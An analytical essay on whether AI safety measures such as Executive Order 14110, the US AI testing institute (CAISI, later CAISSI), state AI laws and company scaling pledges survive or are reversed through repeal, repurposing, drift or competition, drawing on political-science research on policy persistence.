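# Whether Partial AI Safety Gains Last or Can Be Reversed

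## What counts as a safety gain, and how one can be lost

Since 2023 governments and companies have taken first steps against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as its use in cyberattacks or in making chemical and biological weapons. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body that the Biden administration set up alongside the order, also had no statute behind it, but it survived the change of president. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman quoted by MeriTalk in January 2026, said it had "many of the same functions"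 under both administrations.

Both steps were partial gains. A partial gain is a step that its supporters believe lowers AI risk without solving the problem. Supporters often hope that such steps will work as a ratchet, with each step easier to take than to undo, so that gains accumulate. Whether gains accumulate may depend on the instrument, meaning the form a gain takes.

| Instrument | An AI example | Who can undo it |
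|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | The next president, alone |
| Institution | The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | The department that houses it, unless a statute protects it |
| Statute | Colorado's AI Act (2024) | The legislature; a court or a higher level of government can also override it |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how organisations manage their AI systems | The standards body; where the standard is voluntary, users can ignore it |
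| Shared practice | Testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release | Each developer, for itself |
| Company pledge | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | The company |

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026.

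A gain can also be codified, which means writing into statute something that had rested on an executive decision or a voluntary practice. Obernolte wants to do this for CAISI because he considers it unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency from nothing. A House committee advanced his bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). House Republicans hope to pass it before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

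Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can remove a safety gain. Under "floor" pre-emption, federal law overrides only weaker state laws, and stricter ones remain in force. The argument over the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the safety of the most capable models, centres on whether its pre-emption should be only a floor. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed replacing that bar with a floor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.

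The constituency of a policy is the people and organisations that benefit from it and would fight to keep it. CAISI's constituency includes at least one large AI developer, OpenAI. The company has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### Six ways to lose a gain

Repeal is the open cancellation of a rule, order, body or pledge. Repeals are easy to count because each has a date and a signature. They can also be indiscriminate. Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, in a single document. That count comes from a later Trump order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025).

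Repurposing, which political scientists call conversion, keeps a body or rule in existence but changes its purpose. The renaming of the American institute is the obvious candidate, though observers disagreed about it from the start. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" among the body's tasks. It also gave the body the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", while Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. The task list contains some support for both readings, and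 only the body's later work can show whether its purpose changed. Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Sidelining leaves a body in place but takes away its money, leadership, publicity or influence. The Associated Press found that by November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But sidelining can be hard to tell from promotion. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics of closer ties to the White House fear that officials there will mute CAISI's findings, while others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps a larger budget.

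Drift happens when a rule stays the same but loses effect because the world changes. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing, that threshold will cover fewer of the models that matter, even if the text never changes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was also concerned about the speed of change when he attacked a proposal to block state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

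When lawmakers delay a rule, the duty it creates has been adopted but does not bind anyone yet. Delay is probably easier for politicians than repeal, because they do not have to argue against the rule itself, and it gives the rule's opponents more time to fight it. Colorado's lawmakers postponed their 2024 AI Act, then replaced it in May 2026.

Non-compliance means that a rule or commitment stays in place but the people it binds do not follow it. If nobody checks, outsiders will not know. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

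### Why counting repeals misleads

Counting repeals would overstate the loss from Executive Order 14110 by treating it as total, and would miss what was lost at CAISI.

CAISI stopped performing one of its functions, releasing reports on AI systems, while its name stayed the same. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. That autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", an order described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Yet the mission on the new web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the same sentence as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI". Colorado's AI law is a similar case. A list of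 states with an AI law would include Colorado both before and after its law was replaced in May 2026, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns for stronger rules, says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The opposite error is to count a gain as lost when its function continues without the name or text that first supported it. In February 2025 the data company Scale AI announced a research partnership with what was then called the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the first resulting test, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared in October 2026, after the institute had been renamed twice. Early government access to new models has also been revived. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with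 the institute. Trump revoked Biden's order, but on 2 June 2026 he signed his own, on a voluntary framework for such access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers may let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the text survives, whether the practice survives, and whether either reduces risk. Official records show whether the text survives. Checking the practice takes audits or reporting from inside the organisations. The effect on risk is by far the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody took the step.

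In the case of DualChem, the partnership and the testing both survived, but that alone does not reduce risk. Scale tested about 30 leading models on questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends, and found that models mostly answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. This finding is useful, but risk falls only if developers or officials act on it, and Scale's head of policy said that the decisions belong to the government.

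### Whose gain?

The people who reversed these measures did not think they were giving up safety. In the order that followed the revocation (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described earlier AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" that had passed "under the guise of national security". Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". These are separate objections. Someone who accepts that the risk is real can still find a given rule too burdensome, while someone who thinks the risk is speculative will object even to a light one.

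The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A more modest complaint from CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, is harder to dismiss. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A legislature that repealed one of these conflicting requirements would be correcting a mistake.

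Retreats can also be a form of learning. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that governors vetoed or otherwise stopped several wide-ranging state bills because they thought them too onerous, and that legislators came back with narrower ones. Supporters of the first bills will count that as a loss, while supporters of the narrower ones may say the first would never have worked. Because of such disagreements, and because even a measure that lasts for decades can be a bad idea, the definition of a partial gain refers to what supporters believe.

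### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first RSP.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110; the US AI Safety Institute dates from the same year.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order.
- **February and June 2025:** The British institute, then the American one, drops "safety" from its name.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
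- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites the RSP.
- **May and June 2026:** Colorado replaces its AI Act (14 May); Trump orders a voluntary framework for early government access to new models (2 June).
- **September and October 2026:** AI companies sign the voluntary White House accord; CAISI becomes CAISSI.
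- **November and December 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress; Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act to spare stricter state laws.

### Three expectations

One view is that safety gains build on one another. A testing body trains staff, companies adapt to its tests, and some of them come to want it to continue. Legislators can copy laws from other states. If this is right, reversals should become rarer as a measure ages, and one measure should tend to lead to the next. The state record offers some support. CCIA itself counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto. The narrower bills that Levy describes fit this view less well, since it implies that gains should not shrink before they grow.

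A more pessimistic view holds that gains are lost once keeping them requires a sacrifice, such as holding back a product, falling behind a competitor or defying a president. Until then, a measure survives because nobody has a reason to remove it. Colorado rewrote its AI act while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. On this view, the measures that survive should mostly be those that require little sacrifice, and lasting a long time unchallenged is weak evidence that a measure is secure. But removing a measure can also become politically risky. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters in that month's elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

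The remaining expectation is that a measure's legal form determines whether it lasts, because the form sets how many people must agree to undo it. One signature ended Executive Order 14110, whereas the moratorium on state laws needed Congress and lost by 98 votes in the Senate. Under the same political pressure, orders and pledges should therefore be undone before statutes, largely regardless of what they contain. Two cases don't fit this well, since CAISI survived without a statute and Colorado's act did not survive despite being one. A deeper difficulty is that legislators tend to write into law what already has wide support, so a statute may last mainly because of that support rather than its form. Comparing the same measure in two forms would help separate these effects, and CAISI may allow that comparison if Congress passes the bill to codify it.

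## Theories of why policies last or unravel

Codifying CAISI would protect it only by making it harder to abolish, and the same is true of any partial gain. Whoever holds power will undo a gain when the benefit to them outweighs the difficulty. That difficulty can include winning a vote in Congress, facing a lawsuit, fighting the people who liked the measure, and paying for a replacement. A gain survives only while the difficulty outweighs the benefit. It works as a ratchet, becoming more secure over time, only if the difficulty grows faster than the benefit.

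A rule can become harder to undo every year and still be reversed if the benefit of undoing it grows faster than the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that undoing a rule would initially cost a government four times what it would gain. The cost rises by 10% a year as companies adapt to the rule, but the benefit rises by 40% a year because the rule is holding back an increasingly valuable product. The benefit overtakes the cost after a little under six years. The benefit can also rise suddenly when an election replaces an official who likes the rule with one who campaigned against it. For a gain to outlast several governments, the cost of undoing it must be high enough to deter the most hostile of them.

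### What makes a policy harder to undo

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two thirds, and a second red raises it to three quarters. Once the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black, another red raises the chance by only 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the early draws largely settle it. In Pierson's sense, a policy is path-dependent when each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder and harder.

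Pierson lists four conditions that produce this effect, borrowed from the economist Brian Arthur, and an AI testing institute could plausibly meet all of them. Set-up costs are high, but once a government has recruited specialists and built secure facilities, it can run further tests cheaply. Staff get better at testing with practice. Developers gain more from a test when other governments accept the result, which is a coordination effect. And companies that expect the institute to last will hire people to deal with it, which helps it to last.

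Pierson thinks politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. A badly run agency rarely faces a competitor that can take its customers, and voters struggle to tell which policy caused which result. Politicians also have short time horizons. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to work on the long-term finances of Social Security because he saw them as "some other guy's problem". Changing course usually means spending money and losing goodwill now for benefits that go to a later officeholder, so politicians tend to leave existing policies alone.

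With AI safety rules, however, the rewards of repeal often come before the harms. Repeal can quickly bring faster product releases and a grateful industry, while an accident that the rule might have prevented could come years later, when someone else is in office. Politicians with short horizons would then find the rule easier to abandon. This is a serious problem for applying Pierson's optimism about durability to AI.

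Economists have also disputed how common path dependence is. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that markets usually correct bad paths, because investors can profit by backing a better alternative. Pierson replied that this correction is weak in politics, where nobody can buy shares in a better institution. His reply applies well to a government testing institute but much less well to a company pledge, because companies operate in a market where rivals that made no pledge can compete for the same customers and investors.

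Much of the difficulty of undoing a policy comes from the groups that defend it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik examined American reforms that served the general public but hurt organised interests. He argued that passing such a reform does little to secure it, because the losers stay organised while the public loses interest. On his account, airline deregulation lasted because it broke up the old industry and led airlines to invest in new ways of competing. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but created no comparable group of defenders, and Congress later opened new loopholes.

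A policy can also build a constituency by accident. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) describe how this happened with private health insurance in the United States. In the 1930s, policymakers exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax. Members liked the benefit, employers and hospitals learned to run the private system, colleges trained accountants for it, and workers without cover began asking for it. Membership of the Blue Cross plans rose from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. By then a public system had far more opponents than it would have had a decade earlier.

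AI safety rules start at a disadvantage here because their main beneficiaries, the people spared an attack, never learn that a rule prevented it. Auditors, testing companies, agency staff, and developers that have already paid to comply are likelier to defend the rules, since they have a stake in keeping them. But Levin and colleagues warn against policies whose first beneficiaries gain by keeping others out. For example, a developer that wins government contracts because few rivals have passed a safety test has reason both to defend the test and to keep it hard for rivals to take.

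Policies are also harder to reverse when more people can block a change. If a repeal needs a president and two chambers of Congress, and each has an even chance of supporting it, all three will support it one time in eight. This assumes that they decide independently, but they may act almost as one when the same party controls all three. The main remaining obstacle is then the Senate filibuster, which lets 41 of 100 senators stop most bills. Levin and colleagues contrast the American system with parliamentary ones such as Canada's, where reversal is easier, and give Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 as an example. Their argument implies that a brief surge of public support for AI rules would have a more lasting effect in the United States than in Canada, provided that Congress passes a law before the surge ends. If it doesn't, the same obstacles make it harder to pass one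 later.

Emergencies can produce such surges. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew during the world wars and the Depression and then shrank, but not to its earlier size. Agencies and precedents outlived each emergency, and the public had grown used to a larger role for government. If AI follows this pattern, a serious incident could do more to get safety rules adopted than years of argument, and some of the rules would remain after the alarm passed. But Higgs was criticizing this kind of growth, and emergency powers can last whether or not they help anyone. A government afraid of a foreign rival might also use an emergency to speed up AI development.

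Levin and colleagues wanted to trigger path dependence deliberately in climate policy. With climate change, time is short, no central authority is in charge, the people seeking a solution also cause the problem, and governments keep putting off the costs. They compare the task to a former smoker paying someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she expects her resolve to fail. They ask whether a policy is immediately hard to reverse, whether its first supporters become more attached to it, and whether it draws in new ones. They consider growing support essential, and immediate protection useful but optional because it only gives that support time to develop.

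They therefore prefer a modest policy that gathers supporters to an ambitious one that nobody defends. They call a large change that a later government reverses "faux paradigmatic", a label that fits Executive Order 14110. They also see a use for delaying a policy's costs until it has taken hold, though they warn that this can entrench low standards. Their evidence is weaker than their confidence might suggest. They chose their examples with hindsight, and past policies that succeeded by accident do not show that anyone can achieve the same result deliberately.

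### How much legal form could matter

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a measure's chances of survival depend on changes of government. It covers eight years, two of which bring a new government. An executive order faces a 2% risk of repeal in each of the six ordinary years and a 40% risk at each change, so it survives with probability 0.98⁶ × 0.6², or about 32%. A statute that faces risks of 1% and 5% survives with probability 0.99⁶ × 0.95², or about 85%.

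The two changes of government account for nearly all of the order's risk. Over eight ordinary years, it would have about an 85% chance of surviving, the same as the statute that has to get through two elections. A ratchet would mean that the risk of reversal falls as a policy ages. For example, if surviving the first change halved the order's risk at the second, its overall chance of surviving would rise from 32% to 43%.

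The calculation treats each measure separately, which can mislead anyone adopting several measures to reduce risk. Ten such orders would leave about three in force on average. But if a new president revokes them all in one document, as Trump did with Biden's, the chance of losing everything is much higher, even though the average may be the same.

The example also assumes that a policy's legal form determines its risk of reversal. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of how governments oversee their own use of AI, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". They contrast the European Union's statute, which was slow to arrive but durable, with a Canadian directive that gives people a way to challenge automated decisions but that the executive can amend. Even the European case is mixed, because legislators later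 deferred the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Waiting for a statute can also yield nothing, as when Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025.

Their American example only partly fits the claim. The federal government told agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people affected by AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeal, but dropped notice and the right to opt out. The survival of the lists fits the claim, because Congress had written them into statute in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. But appeal, notice and the right to opt out all came from the same executive memorandum, and only appeal lasted, so legal form cannot be the whole explanation.

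How hard a safeguard is to set up and run does not explain why the federal government was quicker to drop notice than appeal. In North Carolina, the main subject of their study, Gaikwad and colleagues found that a list of AI systems fits into an existing office's routine, whereas a complaint process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. By that reasoning, the federal government should have been quicker to drop appeal.

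### Losing the effect while keeping the text

The political scientist Jacob Hacker made drift central to the study of how welfare states shrink. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he argued that opponents of American social programmes often could not repeal them and did not need to, because they could let the programmes drift by blocking updates while the risks facing workers changed. The obstacles that protect a statute from repeal also prevent its supporters from repairing it.

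The faster developers learn to do more with less computing, the faster a threshold like the FRONTIER Act's becomes outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, compares the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, with Biden's order, which used 10²⁶. If a law used the higher figure and the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year (an assumption for illustration), a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year, and a new model could have it without being covered. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would fall below that threshold in just over two years, and below the European one in about four.

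Leading developers may keep using more computing, which would keep their newest models above the threshold. The models that fall below it would then be those that need less computing and have capabilities that were advanced a few years earlier. That matters little if the danger always comes from the newest models, but a great deal if it comes from a fixed skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous when it takes less computing to produce.

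Caputo describes another way the threshold could lose its meaning. Developers can improve a model's results by giving it more computing power to reason with while it answers, and a count of training operations may miss this. He was writing in January 2025, when reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Whether or not those reports were right, a law that measures only one source of capability will miss progress from the others. The law's wording could also become outdated, because the European Act regulates "models", while Caputo expects more of the risk to come from "systems" and "agents" built around them.

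Lawmakers can guard against drift by letting officials update the rule. The European Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria current and allows it to designate a model based on its capabilities. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department was likewise expected to replace the initial thresholds. But officials who can lower a threshold can often raise it too, which gives opponents of the rule a way to weaken it.

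Suppose that the statute in the survival example cannot be updated and loses 10% of its remaining effect each year. If it survives for eight years, it retains 43% of its original effect. With an 85% chance of survival, its expected effect is 37%, compared with 32% for an order that officials keep fully up to date. With these invented numbers, drift removes most of the statute's advantage.

Opponents who cannot repeal a measure can do more than wait. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen linked opponents' choice to whether defenders can block a formal change and how much freedom officials have in applying the rule. If defenders are weak, opponents replace a rule that leaves officials little freedom, but repurposing is easier when officials have wide freedom. If defenders are strong and the rule is tightly written, opponents turn to layering,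 leaving the old rule alone and adding new ones that change how it works. For example, a legislature might keep a testing requirement and create a fast track around it. Strong defenders and wide freedom favour drift, since officials can neglect the rule while nobody has the votes to change it.

A testing institute without a statute closely fits the conditions for repurposing, because its parent department can rewrite its mission and its staff have to use judgement about what to test. A statute would strengthen the institute's defenders, but officials could still neglect the institute's tasks unless the statute spelled them out.

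Repurposing can also turn an intact oversight system against its builders' aims. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) formally models a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions and sets up a review process to keep them lawful. The process passes or flags each proposed action and keeps a record, which makes open abuse easier to catch. But officials in a later government can submit different versions of an abusive plan, see which ones pass, and reuse what they learn elsewhere.

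In the simplest version of the model, the probability that this search succeeds is 1 − e^−(m + hxs), where x is the scale of AI use in administration, s is how far the review is standardised, and m is the vulnerability that would exist anyway. The term h is smaller when safeguards are better. With invented values of 0.05 for m, 1 for h and 0.8 for x, raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the chance of successful hidden abuse from 19% to 54%. If the better records also cut the chance of successful open abuse from 50% to 20%, the chance that at least one kind succeeds still rises from 59% to 63%. The reform works as promised but leaves the country slightly more exposed to a hostile successor.

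Peterson also finds that a later, well-meaning government may repair only part of the system, because restructuring becomes more expensive as the system grows. Danger therefore accumulates and is hard to reverse. He recommends limiting how many attempts officials can make, separating the people who review actions from those who carry them out, and speeding up appeals. He does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records.

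The model concerns AI used inside government and is not based on data, so it provides little direct evidence about bodies that test private developers' models. But the worry still applies if an institute obtains early access to unreleased models, because the next government inherits that access and could use it for purposes the institute's founders would have opposed.

Backlash works much faster than drift. Pierson notes, when distinguishing his strict definition of path dependence from looser ones, that some steps along a path provoke a reaction in the opposite direction. Levin and colleagues give the example of the Lacey Act. Congress amended it, with support from environmental groups and the American timber industry, to let the Justice Department seize illegally sourced wood. After the department acted against the guitar maker Gibson, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced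 a bill to narrow the law. The broad coalition that passed the amendment did not prevent a revolt once enforcement produced a sympathetic target, a test that AI rules not yet enforced have not faced.

### Why competition wears down a lone pledge

A company can drop its own pledge without anyone's consent, so whether the pledge lasts depends heavily on how much the company loses by keeping it. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back each new model for three months of safety work. If it leads its rivals by a year, it will still release first. If its lead shrinks to two months, keeping the promise puts it a month behind, and it may lose customers, investors and staff. Its rivals' progress has given it more to gain by dropping the pledge, while the harm from dropping it, mostly some embarrassment, may not have changed.

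The safety value of the pledge may fall at the same time. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, the first developer's restraint protects fewer people. Anthropic used the competition argument when it rewrote its RSP. The argument's weakness is that every developer can claim to be the careful one that has to stay near the front. If they all act on that claim, they create the race they cite as their reason. A lone pledge can still do some good after rivals have caught up, by reducing the number of dangerous models on the market or by showing regulators that a safeguard is practical.

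A company that pledges to hold back only if its competitors do the same avoids most of this loss. The pledge is easy to keep because it stops applying when keeping it would hurt the company, but for the same reason it protects nobody when competition is fiercest. It is valuable because several such pledges might trigger one another. For that to happen, each company has to be able to check what the others are doing, and somebody has to go first or arrange for everyone to start together.

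If all the leading developers accept the same three-month delay, each releases later but in the same order as before. Each could still gain by cheating, and a developer outside the agreement would gain from the others' restraint, so a shared pledge needs monitoring and wide membership. The White House accord began with several large signatories but no announced monitoring.

A law can provide for monitoring and cover many companies, and companies bound by a rule sometimes campaign for it. Levin and colleagues describe "Bootlegger–Baptist" coalitions, in which environmental groups want stricter standards for their own sake and regulated firms want their rivals to face the same rules. Each newly regulated firm then has a reason to join the coalition. The competitive pressure that makes a pledge hard for one company to keep could therefore build support for a statute. It could equally lead the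 company to abandon the pledge and oppose the statute, which is often cheaper.

### Predictions for each instrument

Put together, these theories suggest different strengths and weaknesses for the six instruments.

| Instrument | What should hold it in place | Most likely way to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Agency routines and outside users that would be costly to disrupt | Repeal soon after a change of president |
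| Institution | Trained staff, set-up costs and partners that rely on its work | Repurposing or sidelining |
| Statute | The number of people who can block repeal, and companies that have already complied | Drift, or backlash once enforcement begins |
| Technical standard | Coordination, since each user gains when others use it too | Drift, or a move by large users to a rival standard |
| Shared practice | Experience, and the expectation that other developers will continue | Quiet abandonment after one or two leading developers stop |
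| Company pledge | Reputation, and customers or investors who insist on it | Rewriting when rivals catch up |

Some of the theories' predictions conflict, so evidence could decide between them. If legal form matters most, a statute with no organised supporters should outlast an order with many, but if constituencies matter most, the order should last longer. If the number of actors who can block a repeal matters most, repeals should cluster in periods when one party controls the whole government. Path dependence implies that old measures of every kind are safer than new ones.

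That last prediction can seem true even when it is false. In a made-up example, half of all measures face a 30% risk of repeal every year and the other half face 2%, and these risks never change. In the first year the average risk is 16%. After five years most of the high-risk measures have been repealed, and the average risk among the remaining measures is about 6%. Older measures now look much safer, although no measure has become harder to undo.

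## Evidence from outside AI on how long laws, agencies and agreements last

Researchers need to compare policies that had about the same prospects before anyone decided on them. Otherwise, they may mistake policies that merely survived for ones that became more secure. Close referendums nearly provide this comparison.

### Policies that barely passed and barely failed

In *Persistence in Policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. He counted a vote as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. He checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

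His method, which economists call regression discontinuity, compares proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. A proposal with 50.3% of the vote has almost the same support as one with 49.7%, and bad weather or an exciting contest for governor could have reversed the two results. If narrow winners are far more likely than narrow losers to be law decades later, passing the vote is probably the reason. Comparing proposals that won 70% with ones that won 30% would reveal little about the effect of passing, because they differ in many other ways. The method assumes that nobody can push a count just over the threshold and that narrow winners and losers are otherwise alike. Its results apply most directly to close contests.

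Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that later became law did so in the first years or decades, and after that the gap closed very slowly. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passing takes about 50 years to fall by half.

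About a fifth of the policies that narrowly passed were missing from the law a century later, while nearly two fifths of those that narrowly failed had entered it, so states reversed a narrow defeat roughly twice as often as a narrow win. But Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across topics and across the political spectrum, which suggests that a law forbidding regulation could last as long as a law imposing it.

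His explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum briefly raises interest in a question, then campaigners and politicians move on and nobody makes the effort to reopen it. Policies that had received more news coverage before the election season, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. Neither a policy's projected effect on the state budget nor his own rating of its importance made a difference, so the lasting policies were not just trivial ones. This evidence is indirect, since news coverage is only a stand-in for what legislators were thinking about.

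He also looked for signs that voters warmed to a policy after living with it, or that policies built up support over time, and found none. This is some evidence against the theory that constituencies hold policies in place. However, the theory's usual examples, such as private health insurance, are large programmes that millions of people depend on, whereas many state ballot measures create no obvious group of beneficiaries. Constituencies may therefore be very important to a few policies while making little difference to most.

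Passing a vote has a smaller effect when a policy has wide support. Freitas-Groff could not measure this directly with close votes, so he simulated passing or rejecting policies at random while holding public support constant. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller, which would reduce a gap of 40 percentage points to about 30. The effect is smaller because popular policies have a better chance of passing later if they fail now, and they are no more fragile in this simulation once passed. He estimates a larger effect, around 60 points, for a successful campaign on a policy that nobody would otherwise try again to pass, though this relies on the strong assumption that a first attempt and a fifth attempt have equal effects.

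How soon the losing side tries again depends on who is proposing the measure. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to 1,640 local votes on paying to preserve open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Within five years, places that had narrowly rejected a proposal held on average 0.47 more votes, and passed 0.28 more, than places that had narrowly approved one. The difference in votes held was already 0.3 after one year. The researchers take this to mean that nearly half of the narrow losers tried again because they had lost, and that more than a quarter of all narrow losers won.

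Gill and colleagues found no clear pattern of places that narrowly lost a conservation vote lowering the measure's cost, changing the date or switching the method of finance before trying again. Holding another vote may have been enough in many places, because turnout and knowledge of local questions are low and the result can easily change. The places that lost still did not fully catch up, raising less money for conservation on average than those that won the first time.

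Land votes have persistent sponsors, who often have a particular farm in mind. Some AI policies also have persistent sponsors. Supporters of a federal block on state AI laws lost overwhelmingly in the Senate in July 2025, but by December they had an executive order against those laws. Supporters of a safety law might also try again soon after a defeat, as might opponents seeking to repeal it.

### What presidents revoke

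An executive order, unlike a referendum result, often faces an incoming president who opposes it. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the risk that an order still in force will end in a given year, and relates that risk to the order's features and the politics of the time.

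She found that both mattered. Thrower later reported in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that orders presidents make during conflict between the branches of government last longer, which runs against the usual picture of presidents acting alone. She attributes this to better drafting and wider agreement. A president who faces a hostile Congress has reason to issue an order that opponents can accept.

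Lowande and Poznansky later reported in *Executive Action that Lasts* that Thrower's dataset attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president and missed 20 others. Her main findings broadly held after they corrected these errors. But several of the estimated effects shrank or changed direction when they added or removed controls for other influences, such as war and inflation. The most robust predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who signed an order and a later one.

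The study's preferred, simpler measure was whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. On average, presidents revoked 11% of orders in that period. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher when the president who issued the order had belonged to the party that controlled Congress.

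These risks are much lower than the 40% at each change of government in the survival example. Using 15% instead would double the order's chance of lasting eight years, from 32% to 64%. But the average covers many orders that a new president would never think about, such as changes to the military justice manual. An order that a candidate has campaigned against faces a much greater risk. Executive Order 14110, for example, was revoked within 15 months of its signing.

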